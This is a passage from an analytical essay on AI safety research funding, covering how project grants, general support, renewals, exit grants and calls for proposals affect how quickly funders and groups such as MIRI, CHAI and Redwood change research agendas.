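Doctoral students are one source of inertia. Suppose a centre has 20 of them, each staying five years, so four arrive and four leave each year. Its director loses faith in the old agenda, lets current students finish their dissertations on it and puts all new arrivals on something better. After two years, 60% of the students are still on the old agenda. That share falls to half only after two and a half years, which would be a very slow response in the delay model even though the director acted at once.

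A funder with annual renewals couldn't speed up this shift much without stranding students halfway through their degrees. The new students' work would show that the centre had already changed direction, even while most students were still working on the old agenda.

Faculty posts last longer than grants. A university that hires a professor for expertise in one method may employ that person for decades, and the professor will tend to supervise work they know. CHAI's senior members also held posts at three universities, so Russell couldn't simply reassign them as the head of a small nonprofit might. This could slow a change of direction across the whole centre, but it also lets one professor try something new without everyone else's agreement.

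Specialized staff also face the pivot penalty, the loss of impact that often follows a change of subject. At MIRI, some of the people best suited to the 2017 directions left when those directions lost favour. Leaving hurt them, but it meant that MIRI didn't choose its next work to suit their skills.

The best evidence would come from people who can choose an agenda without these costs. The following comparison is one proposed way to look for it.

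| What to examine | If the agenda persists on its merits | If the group is entrenched |
|---|---|---|
| New students who have the same funding for any topic | Many choose the old agenda | Most choose something else when they can find a supervisor |
| Graduates and staff who leave | Many continue the work elsewhere | Most drop it |
| Researchers with no tie to the group | Some take up the agenda | Very few do |
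| An offer to pay for a year of retraining | Changes little | Leads people to move and stay moved |
| When the group changes topics | After important results | After senior people leave |

No single row is reliable. Students who apply to a centre often like its agenda already, so what they choose after arriving is better evidence than why they came. Graduates may drop the work because AI companies pay them to do something else, so a fair comparison would include graduates of similar groups with other agendas. An offer of retraining money can also be misleading evidence, since many of the NIH scientists whom the government paid to change topics returned to their old ones when the award ended.

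Leaders can also help by stating in advance what would make them stop, as Soares did with his deadline. A centre that can't name any such condition may still be right to continue, but outsiders have less reason to trust its judgement.

By these measures, MIRI doesn't look entrenched in 2020. Its leaders dropped the work because its results were disappointing, and people left afterwards. MIRI had no degree programme or tenured posts, so it had few of the usual commitments that make it hard for an institution to change direction.

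The 2016 and 2021 grant notices don't show whether CHAI's research agenda lasted on its merits. The funder's renewal is weak evidence that the research deserved to continue, because student training was one of the stated purposes and CHAI could have trained students well on several different agendas. A better study would group CHAI's students by the year they arrived and record their dissertation topics, later papers and work after leaving. Most of this information is public. If students who arrived after 2021 kept choosing the 2016 topics while Berkeley offered them good alternatives, and kept working on those topics elsewhere, that would be strong evidence that the agenda lasted on its merits.

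## What project grants and calls for proposals do differently

General support let MIRI's leaders end their main research project without asking a funder. Alignment funders vary a lot in how tightly their project grants restrict researchers.

### A project grant from proposal to end

Applying for a project grant can take months. *The Alignment Project*, a notice on the British government's grants site, describes a £15 million international fund for alignment research whose backers include the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Schmidt Sciences, ARIA and Anthropic. According to AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, shortlisted applicants spend four weeks on a full application with a research sponsor, then wait three to five weeks for a decision.

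Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes their plan. ARIA's *Basic Research Grant Funding Letter* (2024), a template for basic research in any field, is one of the stricter examples. The grantee may not change the project's activities without ARIA's prior written agreement. ARIA can also ask for changes, which the grantee may not unreasonably refuse. After each quarterly review, ARIA may raise, cut or end the grant, or redefine the expected outputs.

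Coefficient Giving's terms are looser. Its *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* page tells grantees to raise budget adjustments and significant changes of activity with their programme officer. This implies that they can make small changes to the work without asking, though the page doesn't define "significant". Programme officers check progress mainly through calls and direct questions. Some grants pass through a community foundation that requires written reports, but Coefficient Giving typically doesn't see these and advises grantees to spend very little time on them.

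Schmidt Sciences pays for large multi-year projects as a series of one-year gifts, according to its *Science of Trustworthy AI Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Researchers have some freedom within each year and can spend the money on staff, computing or meetings. But Schmidt Sciences doesn't guarantee funding for later years, which depends on progress towards the goals in the original proposal.

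The British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) checks on its grantees most often. Under DSIT's *Grant Funding Agreement* for the Alignment Project, grantees report monthly, and the payment schedule lists deliverables for each instalment. Grantees must pay for the work and deliver it before they claim the money. A group that starts in January and spends £50,000 a month could spend about £125,000 before the first payment arrives, because it can submit January's claim as late as mid-February and DSIT then has 30 days from approving the claim to pay. A university can easily cover that, but a new nonprofit may not be able to. DSIT's AI Security Institute will consider one advance payment in exceptional cases.

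| Terms | Changing the work | Regular checks | Unspent money and unfinished work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, grants to institutions | Ask about budget changes and significant changes of activity | Mostly calls; written reports vary | Return restricted money or get an extension |
| Schmidt Sciences, 2026 call | Later gifts depend on the proposal's goals | Yearly | Extensions case by case |
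| ARIA, basic research | Written agreement for any change of activity | Quarterly | Repay within 30 days of a request |
| DSIT, Alignment Project | Payments follow a schedule of deliverables | Monthly | Little to return, since DSIT normally pays afterwards |

Project grants also limit how much of the money can support the organization running the project. Schmidt Sciences caps indirect costs, such as rent and administration, at 10% of the award. Coefficient Giving's limit is 10% of direct costs for universities and typically 15% for other organizations. A nonprofit with higher overheads has to cover the rest from other sources, so it will struggle to build up savings from project grants alone.

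If the work runs late, the grantee can ask for a no-cost extension, which gives more time but no more money. Coefficient Giving wants the request at least a month before the grant ends. The US National Science Foundation lets some grantees approve one extension of up to 12 months themselves, according to NSF's *Request a Change to Your Award*. Some of Coefficient Giving's grants have no end date, and the grantee can keep spending the money on the same project until it runs out.

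The rules for individuals are different. Open Philanthropy asked people on its grants for independent study and career changes to report any job, paid programme or other funding that would pay for their time. In its example, someone with $30,000 for six months of full-time study takes a half-time job for the last two months, and can either study for a seventh month or return $5,000. The policy doesn't cover changes in the subject of study, but someone who stops the funded activities altogether normally has to return the money for the remaining time.

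The delay model assumes that the funder of a project grant can act only at renewal, but ARIA's template lets the funder act every quarter. If bad news arrives at a random time, the next quarterly review is six weeks away on average. Adding the half year that the model allows for investigation gives an expected delay of seven and a half months, compared with eighteen months for a two-year grant that the funder reviews only at the end. Two-year general support would be faster than a project grant with quarterly reviews only if *p* exceeded 7/8. Under terms like the template's, ARIA could have redirected its Safeguarded AI grants without waiting two years for them to end.

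However, ARIA reviews projects against their agreed outputs. A project can deliver all of them on time even after its research agenda no longer looks useful, and a reviewer who checks only the outputs will approve another quarter. Frequent review therefore speeds up reallocation only if someone also asks whether the outputs are still worth having.

### Working to a plan written before the results

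Even when a funder decides quickly, researchers end up following an old plan. In its 2025 call for technical AI safety research, Open Philanthropy expected to answer a first enquiry within two weeks, recommended sending a full proposal within six weeks of an invitation, and aimed to decide about two months after that. A two-year project funded on this schedule would end about 28 months after the applicant first described it.

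How much a project grant limits changes in research direction depends on how the applicant words the plan. An applicant who promises to "find out whether a model's internal activations reveal deception" can try a new method when the first one fails. If the plan instead promises three detectors tested on five datasets, the applicant has to build them or ask the funder for a change, even if the first dataset shows that the idea doesn't work.

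Some project grants are as broad as a whole research agenda. The Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2020* (2020) lists $100,000 for Vanessa Kosoy to create a mathematical theory of artificial general intelligence and its alignment, based on her research agenda. She could presumably abandon many ideas and still be doing the work the grant describes. A grant this broad gives a person working alone nearly as much freedom as general support.

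Calls for proposals tend to favour narrower plans. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a 2026 call issued jointly with Schmidt Sciences, ARIA and others, lists well-defined, feasible milestones among its selection criteria. This criterion is reasonable when reviewers have to compare proposals from strangers. But it gives applicants a reason to choose work they can describe in advance, such as a new benchmark, over a question whose second step depends on the result of the first.

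Experienced applicants can get around a project grant's plan by proposing work that is already half finished, as many NIH applicants reportedly do, and using some of the money to explore something else. Newcomers have less finished work to propose, so the plan probably restricts them more.

### When a restriction changes nothing

A project restriction can also have no effect on what an organization does, because money is fungible. Suppose an organization has $2 million in unrestricted funds this year and plans to spend $500,000 on an interpretability project and the rest on other work. If a funder then offers $500,000 for that project only, the organization can accept it and move its own $500,000 to other work, as it could with an unrestricted grant.

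| | No grant | $500,000 project grant | $500,000 of general support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability project | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Everything else | $1,500,000 | $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Total | $2,000,000 | $2,500,000 | $2,500,000 |

Suppose an organization already plans to spend $500,000 of its own money on an interpretability project, and a funder gives it a $500,000 grant restricted to that project. The organization charges the project to the grant and spends the $500,000 this frees on other work. The funder will correctly report that all its money went to interpretability, but in practice it has given general support, because interpretability gets no more than it would have got anyway.

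The restriction does have an effect if the organization would otherwise have spent less on the project. Suppose it would have spent only $200,000 of $2.5 million in unrestricted money on interpretability. The project grant requires it to spend at least $500,000, so the restriction shifts $300,000 to interpretability. An organization with no other money can't offset any of the restriction, so the same wording can tightly control one independent researcher and have no effect on a large laboratory.

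A project grant may not restrict an organization at first, because it funds work the organization wants to do, but it can slow the organization down if those plans change. Suppose that halfway through the year the organization in the table learns that its interpretability project isn't worth continuing. Under general support, it can immediately move the project's remaining $250,000 to something else. Under the project grant, it has to keep spending the money on interpretability, get permission to change the project, or return the money.

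Levine says that before making such grants, Open Philanthropy asked why the applicant couldn't pay for the proposed project out of existing funds. When an applicant has little money, he suggests that unrestricted support may be better. If the applicant has enough but would rather spend it on something else, he wants to know whether they have a good reason and whether they would do good work on the project if the funder paid for it.

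The organization in the table fails this test, because it can pay for the project and intends to. The funder could still make the grant if it likes the organization's other work, but it should judge the grant by that work. Levine's second case is harder, because a restriction has the most effect when the grantee doesn't much want to do the project, which is also when the funder has most reason to worry about how well the grantee will do it. A funder can push a reluctant laboratory into a new area with a restricted grant, but the laboratory may go back to its old work when the money ends, as many NIH scientists did.

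### How a call changes who does the research

A funder can also support a new area through a call for proposals. The funder describes the work it wants and looks for people who already want to do it, so it doesn't have to persuade an existing organization to change direction.

Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered roughly $40 million over five months, with more available if the applications were good enough. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million. Applicants began with a 300-word description, and Open Philanthropy encouraged people who had barely thought about the research areas to apply. It offered five kinds of grant:

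- research expenses, such as computing and access to AI models
- a single project, typically lasting six months to two years
- start-up money for a new academic laboratory
- general support for an existing research organization outside academia
- money to start such an organization, or a new team within one

A call for proposals doesn't have to lead to project grants. An existing nonprofit could ask for general support, and a professor setting up a laboratory could ask for something fairly close to it. In these cases the funder found applicants through the call, and the grant then left them free to change direction. Open Philanthropy set a higher bar for new organizations, which is understandable, since they have no record to judge.

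By the timetable above, a funder could also choose its first projects about four months after publishing a call, which is less than the half year assumed in the delay model for a willing organization to change direction. The four months don't include the time to write the call or, for some projects, to hire people. Because a call adds new work without ending any old work, it can change the field's mix of research even while every disappointing project continues.

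Schmidt Sciences used its first AI safety programme to bring in academics. It announced 27 projects, averaging about $370,000 each, in *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025). The researchers included Yoshua Bengio at Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, Zico Kolter at Carnegie Mellon and Arvind Narayanan at Princeton. Professors like these are unlikely to leave their universities to join a small alignment nonprofit, but a project grant can pay for students and staff in their existing laboratories.

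The announcement doesn't show how many of the 27 teams were new to safety research. Bengio was already one of the best-known scientists warning about AI risk, so his interest in the subject wasn't a result of the programme. A better measure of its effect would be how many of the students it funded were still working on AI safety two years after the funding ended.

The Long-Term Future Fund made much smaller grants, mainly to individuals and new projects. According to EA Funds, its parent programme, the fund made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million between 2017 and its closure in 2026. The average grant was about $43,000, so the $10 million that Schmidt Sciences spent on 27 projects would have paid for more than 230 grants of that size. The awards in November 2020 ranged from $4,455 for Sam Clarke to help with another researcher's project to as much as $150,000 for Richard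 Ngo's doctorate.

The fund accepted ideas from anyone instead of asking for work in named areas. EA Funds plans to run the fund's successor the same way and expects many of its best grants to go to work it wouldn't have known to ask for. A call that names research areas depends more on what the funder already understands. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its 21 areas were biased towards those its evaluators knew. It also invited entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence, but set a high bar for them. A call can therefore quickly expand an area the funder has noticed. An agenda nobody has thought of yet probably has a better chance through open applications or in a group with general support.

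### The costs of short projects and the case for them

Applying takes time away from research. Suppose a full application takes one researcher two weeks and one in five succeeds. Applicants then spend a total of ten weeks for every award. That is about a fifth of the time funded by a one-year award for one researcher, compared with about 6% for a three-year award. A short first stage can greatly reduce the time spent applying. If everyone first spends half a day on a 300-word summary, and the funder rejects enough of them that half of the full applications succeed, the total falls to about four and a half weeks per award.

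Some of that time improves the work. A researcher who spends four weeks discussing a plan with a knowledgeable sponsor may discover a flaw that would have wasted six months.

Short grants also make jobs insecure. Applicants asked Schmidt Sciences whether its one-year gifts limited them to offering researchers one-year contracts. It replied that it could pay for several years of a post upfront if a university required this. Without such an arrangement, the university has to risk promising a salary it may not have the money for, or the researcher has to accept a shorter contract. EA Funds warns that people who can't get money in time may choose a doctorate or a secure job that does less good. Some will also stop applying, and a funder that looks only at its applications won't notice them.

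The strongest argument for project grants is that they let a funder try someone new cheaply. A funder with no evidence about a researcher can pay $43,000 for six months of their work and learn something from it, while three years of general support for a small organization can cost $2 million. EA Funds expects most of its early grants to achieve little or nothing, but expects a few successes to justify the rest.

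Project grants also make the grantee more accountable. A written plan lets the funder check whether a newcomer did what they proposed, and outsiders can check too if the plan is public. But a plan helps them judge the grantee's effort more than the value of the work, as Redwood found with its first project.

Small grants can take a lot of work to administer. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, one of the fund's managers explains that some of the grants he was most excited about, including grants to individuals, took a disproportionate amount of time and created legal risks for the charity that housed the fund. He had begun to consider only grants the charity could easily handle, which was one of his reasons for leaving. The 2026 joint call avoids this problem by requiring independent researchers to find a nonprofit to manage their award,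 which gives newcomers one more thing to arrange before they can start.

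## What a funder decides at renewal

A call for proposals brings new work into a field, but funders usually stop funding old work only when a grant expires and they decide whether to renew it. In that decision, a funder also judges the people, the budget and what would happen to the organization without the money, so the research agenda can end up a small part of it. The delay model simplified this by assuming that the funder checks whether the agenda has failed and moves the money if it has.

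### From check-in to decision

Much of what a funder knows at renewal comes from talking to the grantee. *An Update to How We're Thinking About Grant Check-Ins* (Davis, 2018) describes how Open Philanthropy's staff did this in 2018, through informal phone calls about every six months. They asked what was working, what had gone wrong and what the grantee planned next. Then they noted any "updates", meaning news that raised or lowered their expectations for the grant. More rarely they noted a "lesson", which changed how they thought about giving, or "impact", a major milestone that had probably made the world better. Publishing a paper counted only as an update.

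When a grant came up for renewal, the staff member responsible skipped an early approval stage, tried to answer the questions they had flagged the first time, and scored their original predictions, rather than repeat the whole investigation. They then decided whether more work was worth funding and whether the strategy needed to change.

According to Levine, Open Philanthropy had stopped publishing these predictions by 2019 and kept them for internal use. Suppose a staff member gave a laboratory a 70% chance of producing a usable lie detector for language models within 18 months, and it didn't. That one miss would mean little, since 70% predictions should fail 30% of the time. But if only three of the same person's ten 70% predictions came true, something would be wrong, because a well-calibrated forecaster would do that badly only about 1% of the time. A funder may therefore learn more about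 its own judgement than about any one grantee by scoring predictions.

Scoring also says little about a research agenda unless the predictions were about the research, which the public forecast for CHAI's first grant wasn't.

Levine's guidance includes other questions worth asking again at renewal, such as whether the funder could get the same work for much less money, who else could pay for it, and why they don't. Staff also had to write down the best case that a grant would achieve nothing and explain why it hadn't persuaded them. They are most likely to examine a research agenda closely at this step, provided the person writing the case against it knows the field well enough.

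### Why most grants don't produce a verdict

Open Philanthropy originally expected to review each grant in depth. It dropped that plan because of its strategy of "hits-based giving," which accepts many failures for the sake of a few very large successes. Davis argues that a funder following this strategy often learns little from a failure. If a grant had a 50% chance of working and didn't, the funder may have no reason to change its views.

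A grant that ends without a breakthrough can be weak evidence against an agenda. Suppose a good agenda has a 10% chance of a breakthrough during one grant and a poor agenda has a 2% chance. A funder that starts out undecided and sees no breakthrough should lower its estimate of the chance that the agenda is good from 50% to 48%. After five such grants, the estimate is still 40%. A funder that waits for clear failure could keep renewing the agenda for a decade.

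Davis says that few grants had clear results, particularly among those meant to build up a field or influence policy. One that did was for a programme that helped Haitian farmers get seasonal work in the United States. It placed 58 farmers against a goal of 150, and Open Philanthropy didn't renew the grant, largely because American farmers were less interested than expected and the visa process was harder. After the grant ended, two of the participating farms secured 59 visas for Haitian farmers. Davis acknowledges that Open Philanthropy may have left too early, or that the important work may already have been finished and needed no more money. The results of a year of alignment research will usually be harder to interpret than a count of farmers.

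### The possible outcomes

A funder can renew a grant for a larger amount. Open Philanthropy gave the London Initiative for Safe AI, a research centre that supports London's AI safety community, £563,600 of general support. Its next general support grant to the centre was more than twice as large, at £1,268,000 (*London Initiative for Safe AI — General Support (2025)*). Neither notice gives the grant's length, so the yearly rate may have risen by less.

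A funder can also transfer its grantees to another funder. Open Philanthropy closed its programme for university groups and passed responsibility for funding most university AI safety groups to Kairos, a field-building organization. Open Philanthropy said that it generally liked to move its small-grant programmes elsewhere when it could, and that Kairos had a strong team. Neither reason had much to do with how the groups had performed.

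| Decision | What it does to the agenda | Why it may say little about the research |
|---|---|---|
| Larger grant | Lets the group expand it or add another | The group may have found good people to hire |
| Same size | Leaves the choice with the group | The funder may not have looked closely |
| Smaller grant | Forces the group to choose what to cut | The group may have savings or another donor |
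| Restricted grant | Protects the part the funder likes | Other money can cancel the restriction |
| Exit grant | Gives time to adjust | The funder may be leaving the whole area |
| Handover | Puts the next decision with someone else | The funder may be saving staff time |
| No grant | Ends the work unless other money arrives | The group may not have asked |

A funder that wants less of one agenda can't reliably get it by shrinking a general support grant, because the group decides what to cut. The group could protect its founders' favourite project and drop the one the funder liked. If the funder wants a particular result, it has to say what it wants or restrict the money.

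### When a renewal isn't about the research

Open Philanthropy's preference for backing good people over detailed plans also applies to renewals. A funder that trusts a group's leaders can reasonably renew after an agenda fails, because it expects them to find a better one. Open Philanthropy renewed its support for Redwood in 2022, when Redwood's first project was falling short. But such a funder leaves research priorities to the grantee, so a renewal doesn't show that it endorses the grantee's current work.

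Fear of causing a group to collapse also makes funders more likely to renew. A group can manage without a funder that provides 10% of its budget, but losing one that provides 70% may put most of the staff out of work, including people whose projects the funder would like to keep. It is hard to know how often this fear decides a renewal, because a funder has little reason to announce that it kept paying for an agenda it doubted.

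A grant should also be judged differently when the funder is the only large donor. Levine says that Open Philanthropy usually treats each grant as a fairly small addition that it can assess on its own, unless it is effectively the only funder in a field. It comes close to that position in AI safety, where it supplied about 70% of the 2025 funding that Manifund counted. Closing one group can remove the people who train another group's recruits or check its results, so when Open Philanthropy decides on one organization's grant, it is also partly deciding what the field will look like.

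Sometimes a donor changes its mind about a whole subject. In 2024 Good Ventures decided to stop funding a handful of areas that made up less than 5% of its annual giving. Alexander Berger, who leads Open Philanthropy, apologized to the affected grantees for the surprise. Good Ventures also ruled out research on whether AI systems could deserve moral concern, a new area that Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore, but it reopened the area in October 2025. A researcher could therefore have brought the same proposal on that subject to the same staff in both years and received different answers.

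### Waiting in the queue

Limited staff time may now be the most common reason why a renewal decision doesn't reflect the funder's opinion of the work. In May 2026 Luke Muehlhauser, who works on AI governance grants at Coefficient Giving, explained why an organization could be doing well in the funder's judgment and still be short of money. It might be trying to find other donors, or the extra work might be good but below the funding bar. It might have found new uses for money soon after its last grant, and the staff couldn't investigate such claims from every grantee every few months. Or it might be waiting for a renewal or an expansion that nobody has time to review soon.

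He worked for the funder and was discussing a post meant to attract job applicants, so he had some reason to stress the shortage. The admission is still unusual. An outsider who saw one of these groups get no new money might conclude that the funder had lost interest in its agenda, when nobody had yet considered the question.

One commenter, who had sometimes evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, was puzzled by the shortage of grantmakers. That fund hires people for a month or two to move millions of dollars to groups that seem good and underfunded, and the commenter argued that if this works, Coefficient Giving should be able to do it too. Muehlhauser replied that graders with more time and background might make different decisions. He also said his team would spend most of any new staff time working out strategy and finding founders for new organizations, which takes much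 longer than answering applications. So hiring more grantmakers wouldn't necessarily shorten the queue for renewals much.

Short grants make the problem worse. Suppose a funder has 200 grantees and enough staff for 150 investigations a year. If it makes every grant last one year to keep annual control over each grantee, 200 renewals fall due each year. The staff can't investigate them all, even if they ignore new groups, so they may hurry all 200 decisions. With two-year grants, 100 renewals fall due each year, which leaves time to investigate 50 new groups. With three-year grants, about 67 fall due, which leaves time for 83.

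The queue also gives a funder more to gain from letting grantees decide. The delay model allowed half a year for an investigation. If it takes a full year, one-year project grants have an expected delay of 18 months instead of 12. Two-year general support is then faster whenever *p*, the chance that the grantee acts on bad news itself, is above 1/3, down from 1/2. For three-year general support, the break-even value falls from 2/3 to 1/2.

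### Exit grants

A funder can go from large support to an exit grant in eleven months, as happened with the Center for AI Safety, which works on research, field-building and advocacy. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* records $5,160,000 in November 2022, and Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)* records another $4,025,729 the following April. The exit grant of $1,866,559, for about one more year, came in October 2023.

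Open Philanthropy gave no reason in its notice, and there doesn't seem to be a public explanation elsewhere, so the decision can't be used as evidence that the funder thought poorly of the centre's research. Other possible reasons include the advocacy, the centre's other sources of money and a change in the funder's own plans, but there is no public evidence for any of these either.

Open Philanthropy gave an exit grant to Future of Research, a group that wanted to improve how science is done. Longterm Wiki's *Future of Research — Exit Grant* reproduces the funder's explanation, which was about its own circumstances. Open Philanthropy had paid less attention to science policy than it expected to, and no longer felt able to evaluate the group's work properly. It had previously given $300,000 for two years. The exit grant added $150,000, enough for one more year at the same rate.

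A year's notice is humane, but it can prolong work on a failing agenda. In the delay model, the expected delay under one-year project grants doubles from one year to two if the group spends a one-year exit grant on the same work. If the exit grant is unrestricted, the group has less reason to please the departing funder, since it has no next grant to protect, but it now has to worry about what other donors will like.

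An exit grant helps people plan only if they can count on getting it. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the discussion site LessWrong, has advised people considering a career change to largely discount Open Philanthropy's staff telling them to expect future grants or guaranteeing an exit grant. He thought the same was true of many or most funders, but that people tended to trust Open Philanthropy too much. He advised negotiating for two or three years of funding at the outset, or finding a second funder as a backstop.

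An Open Philanthropy employee replied that its career-transition grants were one-off by default, that most lasted less than a year, and that recipients generally knew this. That addresses the worry about those grants fairly well, but it does little to address the worry about organizations whose leaders have had an encouraging conversation about next year's funding. The grant to the Center for AI Safety shows that the funder does make exit grants, but nobody has published how many departing grantees got one and how many got nothing.

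### Guessing what the funder wants

A grantee with general support may be legally free to change its agenda but not feel free to, because its leaders know the same funder will review them again in a year or two. So they try to work out what the funder will want to see. Levine says that, as best Open Philanthropy can tell, many grantees are constantly trying to guess what they can get funded. He was concerned that they ask for too little money, but grantees who guess how much to ask for will also guess which subjects to propose.

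The guessing can also speed up a shift. If a funder has noticed a promising agenda, some grantees will move towards it before their renewals, so the money will shift before the funder makes any formal decision. Grantees will be slower to move towards something the funder hasn't noticed or is known to dislike. A single value of *p* doesn't capture this difference. A field with one dominant funder could therefore take up the funder's good ideas quickly but take longer to correct the funder's mistakes.

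Habryka made a much stronger version of this complaint. He called Open Philanthropy's money "funding with unusually hard-to-notice strings attached". He thought the funder was avoiding things that might look strange, embarrass its main donor or lose it political allies. He also thought it wouldn't tell grantees this directly, and that those who didn't take the hint would get less money or none. He described his account as speculative in its details but was confident about the broad trend. He had a stake in the matter, since he says Open Philanthropy had stopped funding most of his organization's programmes.

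Moskovitz answered some of this in 2024. He objected when people reduced his reasons to public relations, and said energy, attention, stress and political influence were limited too. "I do want agency over our grants", he wrote, adding that he would like other donors to fund the work he was leaving. Relying on Habryka's account of how people felt, he accepted that "there is empirically a chilling effect from my decisions" and said he hadn't intended one.

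Muehlhauser, who posts as lukeprog, gave the staff's side in *lukeprog's quick takes*. He said the AI staff disagreed a lot about which grants deserved funding. He confirmed that Good Ventures didn't consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center policy work, one of Habryka's main examples. But he said his team had consistently found other donors for such work, and that there weren't enough good projects. He also shared a colleague's list of cases in which staff and grantees had criticized leading AI companies, and corrected it after Habryka pointed out that it included a journalist whose publication the funder had never supported.

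The list is decent evidence that grantees can criticize AI companies and keep their funding. It doesn't show whether publicly criticizing Good Ventures or Moskovitz could hurt a grantee's chances, which was Habryka's narrower claim.

Some of Habryka's guesses haven't held up well. He thought, with a lot of uncertainty, that Redwood couldn't have got money from Open Philanthropy if it had tried. Shlegeris disagreed at the time, and Redwood has since had its largest commitment yet from the same funder. MIRI, another group on Habryka's list, received Moskovitz's large gift in 2026. These grants came later, and Good Ventures had widened what it would consider in October 2025, so Habryka may still have been right about 2024. Even so, a grantee that relied on his description would have planned for conditions that didn't last.

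His complaint is also mostly about politics, reputation and unusual causes, which may not worry a laboratory choosing between two technical agendas. Its problem is probably that it doesn't know which agenda the funder's staff will prefer in eighteen months, so the safe choice is to keep doing what they paid for last time.

### A second funder, or a year in the bank

A hypothetical group has one year left on its grant and hopes for a three-year renewal. Its current agenda produces one unit of useful research a year, and a new agenda would produce 1.2. Its leaders estimate an 80% chance of renewal if they keep the current agenda and a 60% chance if they switch. The table shows the group's expected research output in each case, ignoring the time needed to learn the new subject.

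| Situation | Keep the old agenda | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| One funder, no savings | 3.40 | 3.36 |
| A second funder rescues the group half the time after a refusal | 3.70 | 4.08 |
| Savings cover one more year after a refusal | 3.60 | 3.84 |

If the group has one funder and no savings, it should stay with the worse agenda, even though it has general support and everyone is being honest. Having either a second funder or savings reverses the decision, even if the main funder's views don't change.

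If the second funder always refused the same groups as the first, however, the numbers would return to those in the first row. Counting funders can therefore be misleading. Habryka and Muehlhauser disagreed even about how much of the money Open Philanthropy influenced came from Good Ventures. Habryka said about 95%, and Muehlhauser said this was untrue, including for his own team.

Open Philanthropy also wanted more donors. Berger called such heavy reliance on one funder a structural risk when he announced the 2024 changes. Habryka says Open Philanthropy had earlier discouraged his attempts to bring in other donors and declined to fund them. A commenter replied that it was natural for Jaan Tallinn, the donor those projects already served, to pay for them, since money from Open Philanthropy would have made them less independent.

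A group can draw on its savings whatever funders think of its work, but it needs general support to build them. A funder may also give less to a group that already has large reserves. A funder that wants honest reports of failure should not cut a grant for this reason, at least until reserves exceed about a year of spending.

### More frequent rounds

Habryka has since built his own funding platform. In *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka 2026), he announced quarterly grant rounds. Donors can read the applications and choose grants themselves or follow evaluators they trust, and nobody can veto anyone else's grant.

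In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes a method in which each evaluator ranks applicants by where the next dollar would do the most good. The participants then take turns giving to the best opportunity left on their own list. When two donors like the same group, they share the cost in proportion to their budgets. For example, one donor might have $10 million and be willing to give a group up to $100,000, while another has $5 million and would give up to $150,000. The first pays about $67,000 and the second about $83,000, because they split the first $100,000 and the second donor covers the last $50,000 alone. A group that one donor turned down could still get money from the other.

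Lightcone Commons adds more independent judgement than independent money. Tallinn and Moskovitz were expected to provide about $15 million of the first round, well over half, and each is already the main donor behind another large AI safety funder. The judges overlap too, since Mowshowitz has evaluated applications for both Lightcone Commons and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. But a group that Coefficient Giving's staff no longer favour can now be evaluated by people who don't work there, though Coefficient's main donor pays for some of them.

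Applications for the first round closed on August 23, 2026, with decisions due two months later. The decisions seem to have come at least a week late, and Lightcone Commons had published the results by mid-November. A reader of the announcement calculated that applicants would wait between two and five months, which he thought was slow. Habryka replied that the average wait should be closer to two months after the first round, and that he hoped to move to monthly rounds in early 2027.

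For urgent cases, a donor can give someone a budget to make grants immediately. If that person gives a project $10,000 and the next funding round also favours it, the first $10,000 of the project's award goes back into the budget, so the person who took the risk can grant that money again.

Faster decisions leave evaluators less time for each application. The platform expects an evaluator to spend at least 40–50 hours getting started and then 20–30 hours on each round. Someone who read 300 applications in 25 hours would have five minutes for each. Evaluators don't have to read everything, and they may already know some groups from earlier rounds. Even so, Mowshowitz (2025) says in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he spent well over the required hours on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rounds and still couldn't investigate every promising application seriously. He had to rely on rules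 of thumb, which are least reliable for unfamiliar research agendas.

A funder can run frequent rounds and still make long grants. A laboratory could hold three years of general support and apply every quarter for money to try something new, without putting its existing income at risk. That would make it easier to start a better agenda soon after finding one, but the old agenda would stay funded until the laboratory gave it up or the three years ran out.

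## How much money moved through renewals and how much through new grants

A funder can change what it pays for without refusing any renewals. The mix of its grants changes in three ways: some grants end, some grantees get more or less than before, and new grantees join. If funders mostly change their priorities at renewals, most of the change in the mix should come from grants that end or change size.

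The split between renewals and new grants doesn't show changes in research within a grant, even large ones. Redwood moved from interpretability to AI control, but Open Philanthropy recorded its funding before and after the move as general support.

### The pause and the new bar

In November 2022 Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments in its "longtermist" programmes, which aim to protect the long-run future. These programmes covered risks from advanced AI, biosecurity, and growing the effective altruism community, which tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. The share price of Meta, which Moskovitz co-founded, had fallen. More groups were also asking for money, and other funding had shrunk, partly because FTX had collapsed.

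Some grants still went out. Good Ventures' *Grants Database* lists at least five AI grants dated November or December 2022, worth $1.5 million in total, including $625,000 of general support for FAR.AI. The pause ended around the turn of the year. In *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, Karnofsky (2023) explained how Open Philanthropy had set its new funding bar.

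Team leaders ranked nearly all the longtermist grants they had made in the previous 18 months, along with some made by the FTX funders. They compared any two grants by asking which they would make if they could make only one. They sometimes ranked parts of a grant separately, since a project's first $1 million might do much more good than its second. Karnofsky merged the lists, mostly deferring to the team leaders, and divided the result into tiers.

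He then compared the cost of funding everything down to a given tier with what Open Philanthropy could spend each year if it planned to use up its longtermist money in 20 to 50 years. If its investments earned 5% a year after inflation, it could spend about 8% of its starting capital annually over 20 years, or 5.5% over 50. Open Philanthropy decided to fund tier 4 and better, a choice that Karnofsky said involved a heavy dose of intuition. It would also fund tier 5 under some conditions, such as when a grant took little time to investigate.

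About 40% of the money Open Philanthropy had granted in those 18 months would have reached tier 4, and about 70% would have reached tier 5. Karnofsky's best single estimate was that 55% would have cleared the new bar. When a reader asked whether many existing projects would lose their funding, he said he expected more than usual to lose it, though Open Philanthropy generally tried to give organizations time to plan.

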